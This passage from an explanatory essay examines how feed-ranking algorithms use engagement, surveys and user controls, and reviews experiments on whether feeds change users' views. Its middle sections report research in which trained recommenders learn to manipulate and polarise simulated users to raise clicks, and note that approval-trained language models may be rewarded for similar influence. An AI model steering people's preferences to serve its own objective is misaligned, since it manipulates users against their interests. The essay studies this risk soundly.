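A defender of engagement can reply that what people say is no more reliable than what they do as evidence of their preferences. A man might tell every survey that he wants more documentaries and then skip each one. His answers may express who he would like to be, or just what he thinks a respectable person says. If the platform follows his answers, he gets a feed he doesn't watch. Brown concedes that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them, so there may be no settled preference for a survey to discover.

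*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports other problems with these surveys, drawn from a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. Participants often got quite different answers when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger other people. Asking whether something was "worth your time" sets a low bar, and on five-point scales nearly everyone picks 4 or 5. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", which at least spreads the answers out.

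A company can also word survey questions to serve its own interests. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing a question for that reason could make a sound policy easier to defend, but it's a poor way to find out what users want.

Few users see any given survey, so a model has to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop said that such predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. Clicks are a crude sign of what someone wants, but the platform can observe them directly instead of predicting them.

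Engagement also tracks real value to some extent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, effortful actions such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment are better predictors than quick ones of whether a user will stay with a platform. People have also used platforms less when given roughly chronological feeds. In a 2020 experiment, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

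How much return visits reveal about what a person values depends on why people come back. In the two-selves model, impulse can prolong a visit but only the reflective self can begin one, so returning the next day is better evidence of value than staying longer. In practice, people also seem to begin visits on impulse. More than 70% of the participants in the digital addiction experiment often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, and probably few of them deliberated first.

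Platforms correctly say that they already look beyond engagement. Five of the seven at the workshop used some form of survey about individual items. Two older experiments show that platforms have commercial reasons to do this, and that results from the first month can be misleading. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years.

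Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

A more recent trial suggests that a feed can remove some of this material with little loss of enjoyment. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison of an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that ranked toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower and favoured constructive discussion. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, the researchers decided what to demote without asking users what they wanted.

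### Training the ranking on surveys

If behaviour is a poor guide, a platform can ask some users about what they have just seen and train the ranking on their answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a large attempt at this, in which Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers of its short videos to rate how well a video matched their interests, from 1 to 5. When Facebook's existing rules for inferring interest marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A small model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2%.

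Meta then used the new model to adjust the ranking, modestly boosting videos predicted to match users' interests and demoting those that weren't. In a test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. On this evidence, a platform can give people more of what they say interests them without losing engagement or retention.

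But a person can be interested in something without endorsing that interest. The man who stops for car crashes could truthfully say that they match his interests "a great deal", and the improved ranking would then show him crashes that interest him more.

Another group of Meta researchers used a question even further from endorsement. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to two other questions: whether a video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth their time. Their model predicted whether users would return the next day with 78% accuracy from behaviour and background data alone, and with 83% accuracy when they added the answer about returning. Adding the answer to either of the other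 questions made no significant difference.

When the researchers added predicted answers to the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by a tiny but statistically significant 0.03 percentage points. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 points and reports of bad content by 1.36. These drops are improvements for users, who saw fewer things they disliked enough to complain about.

Bakhshi and colleagues present this as a way to align recommendations with users' long-term interests and values, but their question can't show that it does so. Someone who returns every night against her better judgement should answer "very likely", and so should someone who looks forward to it. Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to measuring whether people approve of how they spent their evening, but it added nothing to the prediction of whether they would return. A company that picks its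 survey questions by how well they predict retention would therefore drop that one. However, the study measured only next-day return, which the published conference version of *Retentive Relevance* more cautiously calls "short-horizon retention". Over a year, people might well abandon an app that keeps wasting their time.

### Settings and instructions

Users could instead tell the platform directly what they want. Most feeds already let them mute words, hide posts or ask for less of something, but few do. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that fewer than 10% of their users use such controls, apart from following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed.

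Leaving a setting unchanged does not reliably show that a user prefers it, as a test at Meta illustrates. When users had to choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the numbers by default and users had to choose to see them, 35% left them hidden. If these choices were taken as preferences, the same setting would look almost universally unwanted or fairly popular, depending on the default. Even the 35% does not show that a third of users disliked the numbers, since many may never have noticed they were gone. In Meta's surveys, young people said that trying to change their notification settings was overwhelming.

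People are more likely to use controls when prompted. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through changes such as asking people during a session or putting the control on every post. In the digital addiction experiment, where the surveys walked participants through the process, 89% of those who could set time limits did. Few people use the similar tools on phones and major apps, partly because the tools are deep in a settings menu.

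The tools also have to work at the moment of temptation. Users can cancel most built-in time limits at once, so they can still act on the impulse that the limit was meant to check. Allcott and colleagues are now using data from the same experiment to study a compromise, which is to make users wait before they can extend a limit. Some participants could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait may be enough for users to reconsider, and someone who really needs the app can still get in.

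Even a rarely used control can improve the feed for everyone, because a model can learn from the few people who use it. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it trained a model to predict negative reactions and used the predictions in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

Language models allow a more ambitious control: users can describe the feed they want in ordinary words. Brown, who also thinks that feeds can teach people things about themselves, favours such conversational systems and points out that people might use them even though few use today's buttons. The workshop participants were less sure, and asked why people who won't press a button would write sentences.

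People find it hard to write a good description of the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people design feeds for Bluesky, a social network that allows custom ones. Users often failed to foresee gaps and awkward cases in their descriptions. Someone who asks for "no politics", for example, may not have considered whether that covers a friend's post about a strike at her hospital. The researchers therefore built an interview with questions about such cases, and participants significantly preferred the resulting feeds to those based on descriptions they had written unaided.

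*PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) let people combine several kinds of control over their Bluesky feeds. Participants used broad instructions to set a direction, reactions to single posts to refine it, and filters to remove content. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. It mattered more whether people could check what an instruction had done and fix it if it had gone wrong. The two studies had only seven and ten participants, and they had volunteered to design a feed, which most users of existing controls never get round to doing.

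## Can an algorithm learn to change its users to suit its target?

What people watch affects what they like later, an effect that the model of the impulsive and reflective selves leaves out. A system can therefore raise engagement in two ways. It can get better at finding items that suit a user, or it can change the user's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The second is called a preference shift, meaning a change in what someone wants that results from what the system has shown.

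Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe a general problem in which software whose reward depends on what a person does can increase that reward by steering the person, whether or not the person benefits too. Some of their examples, such as clickbait, were already known tactics, but it is less obvious that software could find a tactic no engineer had thought of.

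### A planner and a calm user

The ranking models described so far predict how a user will react to the next item. Reinforcement learning instead trains software on a sequence of actions, with a reward after each, so that it learns which actions bring the most total reward. In a recommendation system, the state is the user's current condition, the action is the item the system shows, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The transition is the rule for how an action changes the state.

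Suppose a man will see ten items, one per round. While he is calm, he clicks varied news with probability 0.5 and outrage with probability 0.4. Seeing outrage once makes him permanently agitated, after which he clicks outrage with probability 0.8 and news no more often than before.

A one-step learner compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows news in every round, for an expected total of 5 clicks. A planner that counts all ten rounds shows outrage from the start, for an expected total of 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 clicks. Showing news for even one round first would lower the total to 0.5 + 0.4 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.3. The planner needs only enough data to show that many clicks tend to follow early outrage. It wasn't programmed to agitate anyone and doesn't need a concept of agitation.

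In this example, the algorithm needs to look only two rounds ahead to favor outrage, which gets 1.2 clicks over that period, compared with 1 for the alternative. A slower or less reliable change in users would take longer to increase clicks.

The one-step learner can still do harm, because platforms sometimes show items just to find out how people react. If the learner tries outrage in one round in twenty, chosen at random, about 40% of calm users will see it within ten rounds and become agitated. Once the learner has learned their new click rate, it will show them outrage too, since a click rate of 0.8 is higher than 0.5. It then gets more clicks because of a change it had no incentive to cause.

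### What happened in simulations

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by improving its predictions or by changing its users until they are more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users hidden if the learning algorithm can't detect it, as is the case for the one-step learner. They asked whether changing the training procedure could reveal it.

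The researchers first used a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round, so a program trained only on the present reward should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the supposedly short-sighted programs often cooperated, because selection favoured copies whose earlier moves had raised their later scores.

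The second test was a toy news recommender. It was built so that seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the game but not in the recommender.

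If a company tries out several rankers for months and keeps the one that retains the most users, it is selecting for long-run results, even if each ranker predicts only a user's next reaction. Krueger and colleagues didn't test that procedure, but their experiments suggest that it could favour rankers that shift users' preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that plan ahead. They note that a real system's "state" is mostly a record of clicks, which leaves out much about the user. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked the same three articles on student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics. What the system shows users can change these unrecorded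 interests, which affect later clicks. A system that plans ahead can therefore get more reward by changing its users' interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a system learns to do this.

Their simulation had five users, from "strong left" to "strong right". Each user received 30 recommendations, and each recommendation came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user began by clicking left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Drawing on research into polarisation, the researchers added a rule that articles from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click articles from their own side later, up to a probability of 0.75. They then trained a recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state.

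For roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now liked much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it showed him what he had liked from the start. It used the same strategies on partisan users who had not been part of the training.

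However, a crude strategy got about as much engagement by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to the source with the best record. Its random phase would have polarised users a little, but far less systematically. So tampering wasn't necessary for high engagement in this environment, yet Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the algorithm learned to tamper every time they repeated the training.

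### Measuring the shift and penalising it

If a planner can learn to shift preferences, its designers could try to predict the shift and train against it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how the users' preferences would develop under a different recommender. They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under a random feed. They trained the penalised planner to do well on all three scores.

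| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalised planner | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner got the most engagement, but what users ended up choosing had no value by their original standards. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, though it is about 30% compared with the ordinary planner. A company that now runs a short-sighted ranker would lose only about 8% by switching to the penalized planner.

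For these results, the researchers trained and scored the systems with full knowledge of the simulated users. When they relied on their learned model instead, it still ranked the systems correctly but overrated the ordinary planner. They had also designed the environment so that systems would benefit from shifting users' preferences, by making users with certain preferences more predictable.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that planning further ahead can make an algorithm more or less dangerous. They prove that in cases like the calm man's, where one action changes the user permanently, a planner that looks far enough ahead will always make the change if it raises the long-run average reward. In his case, the change raises that average from 0.5 to 0.8. They also model a user who clicks on clickbait and then loses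 trust in the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing clickbait, while a planner avoids it because it counts the later losses. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

### Which changes are illegitimate?

Suppose the calm man is a beginner at chess and the "outrage" is a chess lesson. He clicks the first lesson with probability 0.4, and once he knows the rules he clicks chess videos with probability 0.8. The expected total is again 7.6 clicks, but most people would call this a good recommendation. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues notes that the same mathematics can look benign with a different story, so the formal structure alone may not show which changes are acceptable. Teachers, friends and books also change people's preferences, and a rule against every preference shift would forbid a feed from introducing people to new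 interests.

Researchers have therefore looked for a baseline for judging changes in users' preferences. One candidate is the preferences the user had at the start. With this baseline, a system can't score better by shifting people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, but it is also judged by their original preferences even after they change their minds on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on her own but still gets few political articles because the system relies on an outdated picture of her.

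Serving a user's initial preferences doesn't rule out harmful shifts in what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

The 2022 paper uses a random feed as a baseline to account for changes in preferences that the ranker didn't cause. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have used the preferences people would form if they could see and take in everything available, but nobody can collect such data. A random feed is neutral only in the sense that no ranker chose its contents. If most of a platform's videos are outrage, most of the videos in its random feed will be too. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because ranking influences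 whom people follow.

People also may not develop well when left alone. A man drifting towards a gambling habit would get a feed suited to gamblers, because he was heading that way anyway. A system held to this baseline also can't be rewarded for helping someone do better than they otherwise would, which is the purpose of a tutoring app.

A stricter test compares outcomes with and without the system, judging them by every set of preferences the user might come to have. In the 2024 paper's main example, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently never wants to see conspiracy videos, but once converted he would always want them. A system passes only if both versions of Bob are at least as well off with it as without it. Here, the only system that passes is one that does nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that applying the test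 would probably lead to inaction in many real cases.

Another approach is to let the later self decide, since people often understand a choice better in hindsight. But the system may have shaped the preferences by which the later self judges. Bob approves of his conversion once he has been converted, so training a system to win his later approval rewards it for converting him. Carroll and colleagues think this objective encourages even more undesirable influence than engagement does, and they see a similar problem in language models trained on people's approval of their answers.

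Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should serve the user's well-being while limiting how far it shifts preferences and beliefs, how much conflict it creates between someone's wants and deeper values, and how much the person would reject the result afterwards. It should also keep people's values grounded in sound beliefs. This combination captures more of what people care about than any single baseline. But a thoroughly converted Bob might have no inner conflict and no regrets, so only the condition about beliefs and the limit on the size of the shift could protect him. Somebody still has to choose that limit, and the chess lesson may need a larger one than the conspiracy videos. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that Kanwal and Tran haven't yet tested on users.

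Krueger and colleagues offer a way around some of these problems by focusing on the system's incentive to change people. Removing that incentive doesn't mean rewarding the system for keeping people the same, so they can still change their minds when they come across good arguments. Designers then wouldn't have to decide which preferences are right. However, Krueger and colleagues' attempt to remove the incentive failed in the toy recommender, and the calm man example shows that people can change for the worse without it.

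### The campaign that kept people awake

An experiment on a real platform provides evidence of a related process, in which a brief change to the feed had effects that outlasted it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed the experiment, which ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. For a social-good campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

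The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Total use was still up by about 1% six weeks later, and night use by 3.6% after eight weeks. These are averages for everyone in the group, including the majority who never got a reminder. Users typically receive about 400 videos a day, so even those who got a reminder saw very little change in their feed.

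Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what they call forced exploration. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and so rarely showed them any. With few chances for these users to react to such videos, the mistake never showed up in the ordinary data. The campaign, which was meant to get people off the app, showed them a celebrity, and they watched. When the boost ended, the system used what it had learned to keep recommending the kinds of videos it now predicted they would like, which made the app more engaging.

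Several findings support this account. The mix of recommendations changed for weeks, and categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos tended to gain share. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the two groups used it about equally. Both groups also spent about the same time on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover.

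But the researchers inferred the mechanism from the feed and from users' behaviour, without observing the model update. Celebrity videos gained less over the following eight weeks than games, anime or sports did, which is a little surprising if the system had just learned that users liked celebrities. The researchers also report larger changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but those differences aren't statistically significant. They estimate that night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. That percentage is probably too high, because its base is the average night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign.

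According to the researchers, the system changed more than the users did, because it found tastes they already had. The calm man, by contrast, had no taste for outrage until the planner gave him one. The data can't fully separate finding existing tastes from creating new ones. Users also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, perhaps because the matching had improved or because they had come to enjoy such videos more. Either way, the platform's ranker didn't need to plan anything. Luo and colleagues describe it as scoring videos in much the same way as the other large feeds.

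### Why the simulations may overstate the danger

The evidence that a system can act as if it were strategically trying to shift users' preferences comes mostly from simulations, whose designers assumed that users could be shifted and that the system would be rewarded for shifting them. The simulations show that standard training methods can find such a strategy when it exists, but not how often it exists on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted preference influence occurs in practice. Experiments on live platforms have tested the separate question of whether real feeds change attitudes at all.

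Many deployed rankers also look only a short way ahead. X's published formula, for example, has no term for a post's effect on the reader's tastes. This may be changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend towards optimising for long-term engagement, with published work from YouTube and Meta, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. Planning is also much harder on a real platform than in a simulation with three news sources, because the algorithm has to detect a slow change in taste among everything else that affects whether someone clicks.

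Users can also resist an algorithm's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. Each opinion is a number from −1 to 1. After each click, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people around them and the recommended item. If they don't click, the average leaves out the item.

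In a simplified case, a woman has no friends to influence her, and her previous opinion takes their place in the average. Her opinion starts at 0, and the feed always recommends items at 1. If the weights are 0.5 for her original opinion, 0.3 for her previous one and 0.2 for the item, constant clicking moves her opinion to about 0.29, where it stays. If she then stops clicking, it falls to 0.11 after one step and 0.04 after two. In the full model, users can limit their drift by clicking less whenever their opinions have moved too far, though friends who keep clicking may still pass on some of the feed's influence. Resisting is worthwhile for people who care enough about keeping their opinions to outweigh the enjoyment they give up.

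This model is also theoretical, and its optimistic conclusion depends on assuming that people know what they originally thought, notice when they have moved away from it, and drift back once they stop clicking. The calm man in the other model has none of these advantages, because his agitation is permanent. So the two models differ more in whether the software's effects wear off than in how clever the software is.

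Users could also resist together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a group that gives high ratings to items its members would otherwise have rated at zero, to get the system to recommend those items more widely. A platform that values total engagement gains from this, since more ratings count as more engagement. It therefore has less reason to discourage such a campaign than users like the woman above, who protect themselves by clicking less.

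### What would count as evidence from a live feed

A convincing experiment would have to separate changes in people from changes in their feeds. A platform could randomly assign volunteers to a one-step ranker or a planner for several months. Before and after, it would offer everyone the same selection of items outside the feed and record what they chose. If the groups' choices diverged, the rankers had changed their preferences differently. Repeating the test some weeks after everyone had returned to the same feed would show whether the difference lasted. The sleep campaign had random assignment and a long follow-up, but did not test everyone on the same selection of items.

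Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the planner had learned to change people because doing so served its target. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering could help. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can observe that world, but a company could train a second copy of its planner on simulated users whose tastes never change and compare the two copies' recommendations.

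The clearest sign that a planner had learned to change its users would be recommendations that it predicts will do badly now and pay off only if the user changes. The right-wing articles shown to left-wing users in the simulation were of this kind. A planner might also show unpromising items just to learn about a user, so investigators would have to check whether it kept showing them once it could predict the user's reaction. They would also want to know whether it showed them mostly to people whose tastes were likely to change.

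## How far do feeds change what people think and do?

The users in those simulations changed because researchers had programmed them to. Researchers testing whether real feeds change people have mostly studied political opinions, which are easy to survey and affect other people. In most of these experiments, changing the feed clearly affected what people saw and how long they stayed, but had a small or undetectable effect on what they thought. The clearest evidence of a shift in political opinions comes from the platform X.

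### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so outsiders can compare the two without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and answering a second survey, and 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. The main results cover the 4,965 people who completed the second survey.

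About three-quarters of them had been using the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who didn't. Among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm off with those who kept it. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

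| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the "switching on" column is statistically significant, and none in the "switching off" column is. The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. The investigations were the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% considered them unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on. These estimates are imprecise because fairly few people started on the chronological feed. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy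 priorities, and from 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question.

A combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on. It fell by 0.06 when they switched it off, which could be chance. Neither switch detectably changed people's life satisfaction, party identification or affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to change.

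X's ranking plausibly caused the shift. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both (33% and 32%). The ranked feed also contained more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. Democrats' views hardly moved, so the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

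Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, so the tilt towards conservative posts doesn't show that he ordered it. X has since replaced the ranking system it used in 2023, so the effect today could be larger, smaller or absent.

### Why switching off did not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm on has a different effect from switching it off because of the accounts people follow. Suppose a man with a chronological feed full of local news switches the algorithm on. It shows him a conservative commentator he has never heard of, and he follows her. If he later returns to the chronological feed, he will still see her posts because he now follows her.

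The data partly support this. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. A smaller group also let the researchers see their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among those in this group who had started on the chronological feed, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed than in those of people who had not switched.

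But the explanation rests on a comparison between two different groups, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off were already using it when the study began. A direct test would assign people to the ranked feed for seven weeks and then return some of them to the chronological one.

The two groups may also react differently to the same posts. Those who started on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it. If that is the explanation, the people the algorithm influenced were those who had deliberately avoided it.

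It is also possible that long-time users of the ranked feed had already changed their minds and kept their new opinions. People who find an argument about inflation convincing usually still believe it after they stop hearing it. In that case, followed accounts aren't needed to explain the persistence.

The evidence for this asymmetry is fairly strong. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved people 0.02 in the same direction, and the study had enough participants to detect a reversal as large as the original shift. Results for single questions are less certain. On the Trump investigations, for example, the data are still consistent with a fall of three points after switching off.

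### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Before this study, the best-known test of whether feeds affect political attitudes had found no effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta on that test during the 2020 American election and reported it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). They studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). For three months, a randomly chosen part of each group saw a chronological feed while the others kept the ranked one.

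People on the chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed considerably. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on Facebook the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or political participation, including whether people said they had voted. The study was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

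Other experiments in the same project also changed feeds without changing attitudes. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds, which reduced the political news they saw and left them knowing less about current events. In another, researchers cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarisation.

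Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution, although the company could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the lead academic authors had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to assess the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Such influence could have affected which questions the researchers asked, but it is a poor explanation for the null results, because Gauthier and colleagues, working without any help from X, also found that people's attitudes did not change when they switched the algorithm off.

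The X and Meta experiments agree wherever they tested the same thing. Neither found that switching off a ranked feed changed political attitudes, and neither found an effect on affective polarisation. The X experiment mainly undermines an inference people drew from the Meta results, that a feed has no political influence if removing it changes nothing. The feed may have influenced users years before it was removed.

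This may not be true of Facebook. In 2020, Facebook users who were moved to a chronological feed saw more political content, whereas X's ranked feed contained more politics than its chronological one. Someone who switched Facebook's algorithm on might therefore have seen less politics and had less reason to change their mind. The X study also measured different outcomes, including opinions on Ukraine and the Trump investigations, which may be easier to move than feelings about a party. The asymmetry could reconcile the two sets of results, but nobody has shown that it does. Showing this would take an experiment on Facebook users with little earlier exposure to its ranking, such as people opening their first account.

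Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely offer some indirect evidence that followed accounts prolong an algorithm's influence, because leaving also removes those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced an overall measure of political polarisation. Deactivating it before the 2020 election lowered support for Trump, though by too little to meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the platform's content affected people regardless of the order in which it appeared.

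Iyer suggests the null results may also have occurred because three months was too short, or because people on chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Participants used some of the time they saved to browse TikTok and YouTube, so for them the experiment partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

### Changing what the ranked feed contains

Switching between a ranked feed and a chronological one changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed had fewer insults but more untrustworthy news. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues isolated a single kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Science published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds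 alters affective polarization*.

The researchers built a browser extension that reordered X's ranked feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension could move any post that had at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

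The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. The extension did not change the feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added about eleven a day to others'. Two control groups kept their usual feeds. Afterwards, everyone rated the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

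People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their opponents 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Anger also changed by about five points out of 100 when participants answered questions in the feed, but not when they looked back on the week in the final survey. Time spent on X and the frequency of likes and reshares did not differ significantly. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension.

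Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree shift to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. This comparison may overstate the effect, because the national rise has lasted for decades, while the researchers measured the shift a day after the experiment ended and don't know whether it persisted. They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

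A longer experiment produced a similar but somewhat smaller change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election, applying them to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. One ranking favoured posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, another also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from 95 credible sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or were likely to interest both sides.

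On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees, partly by making people cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and rose by about 19 seconds on X.

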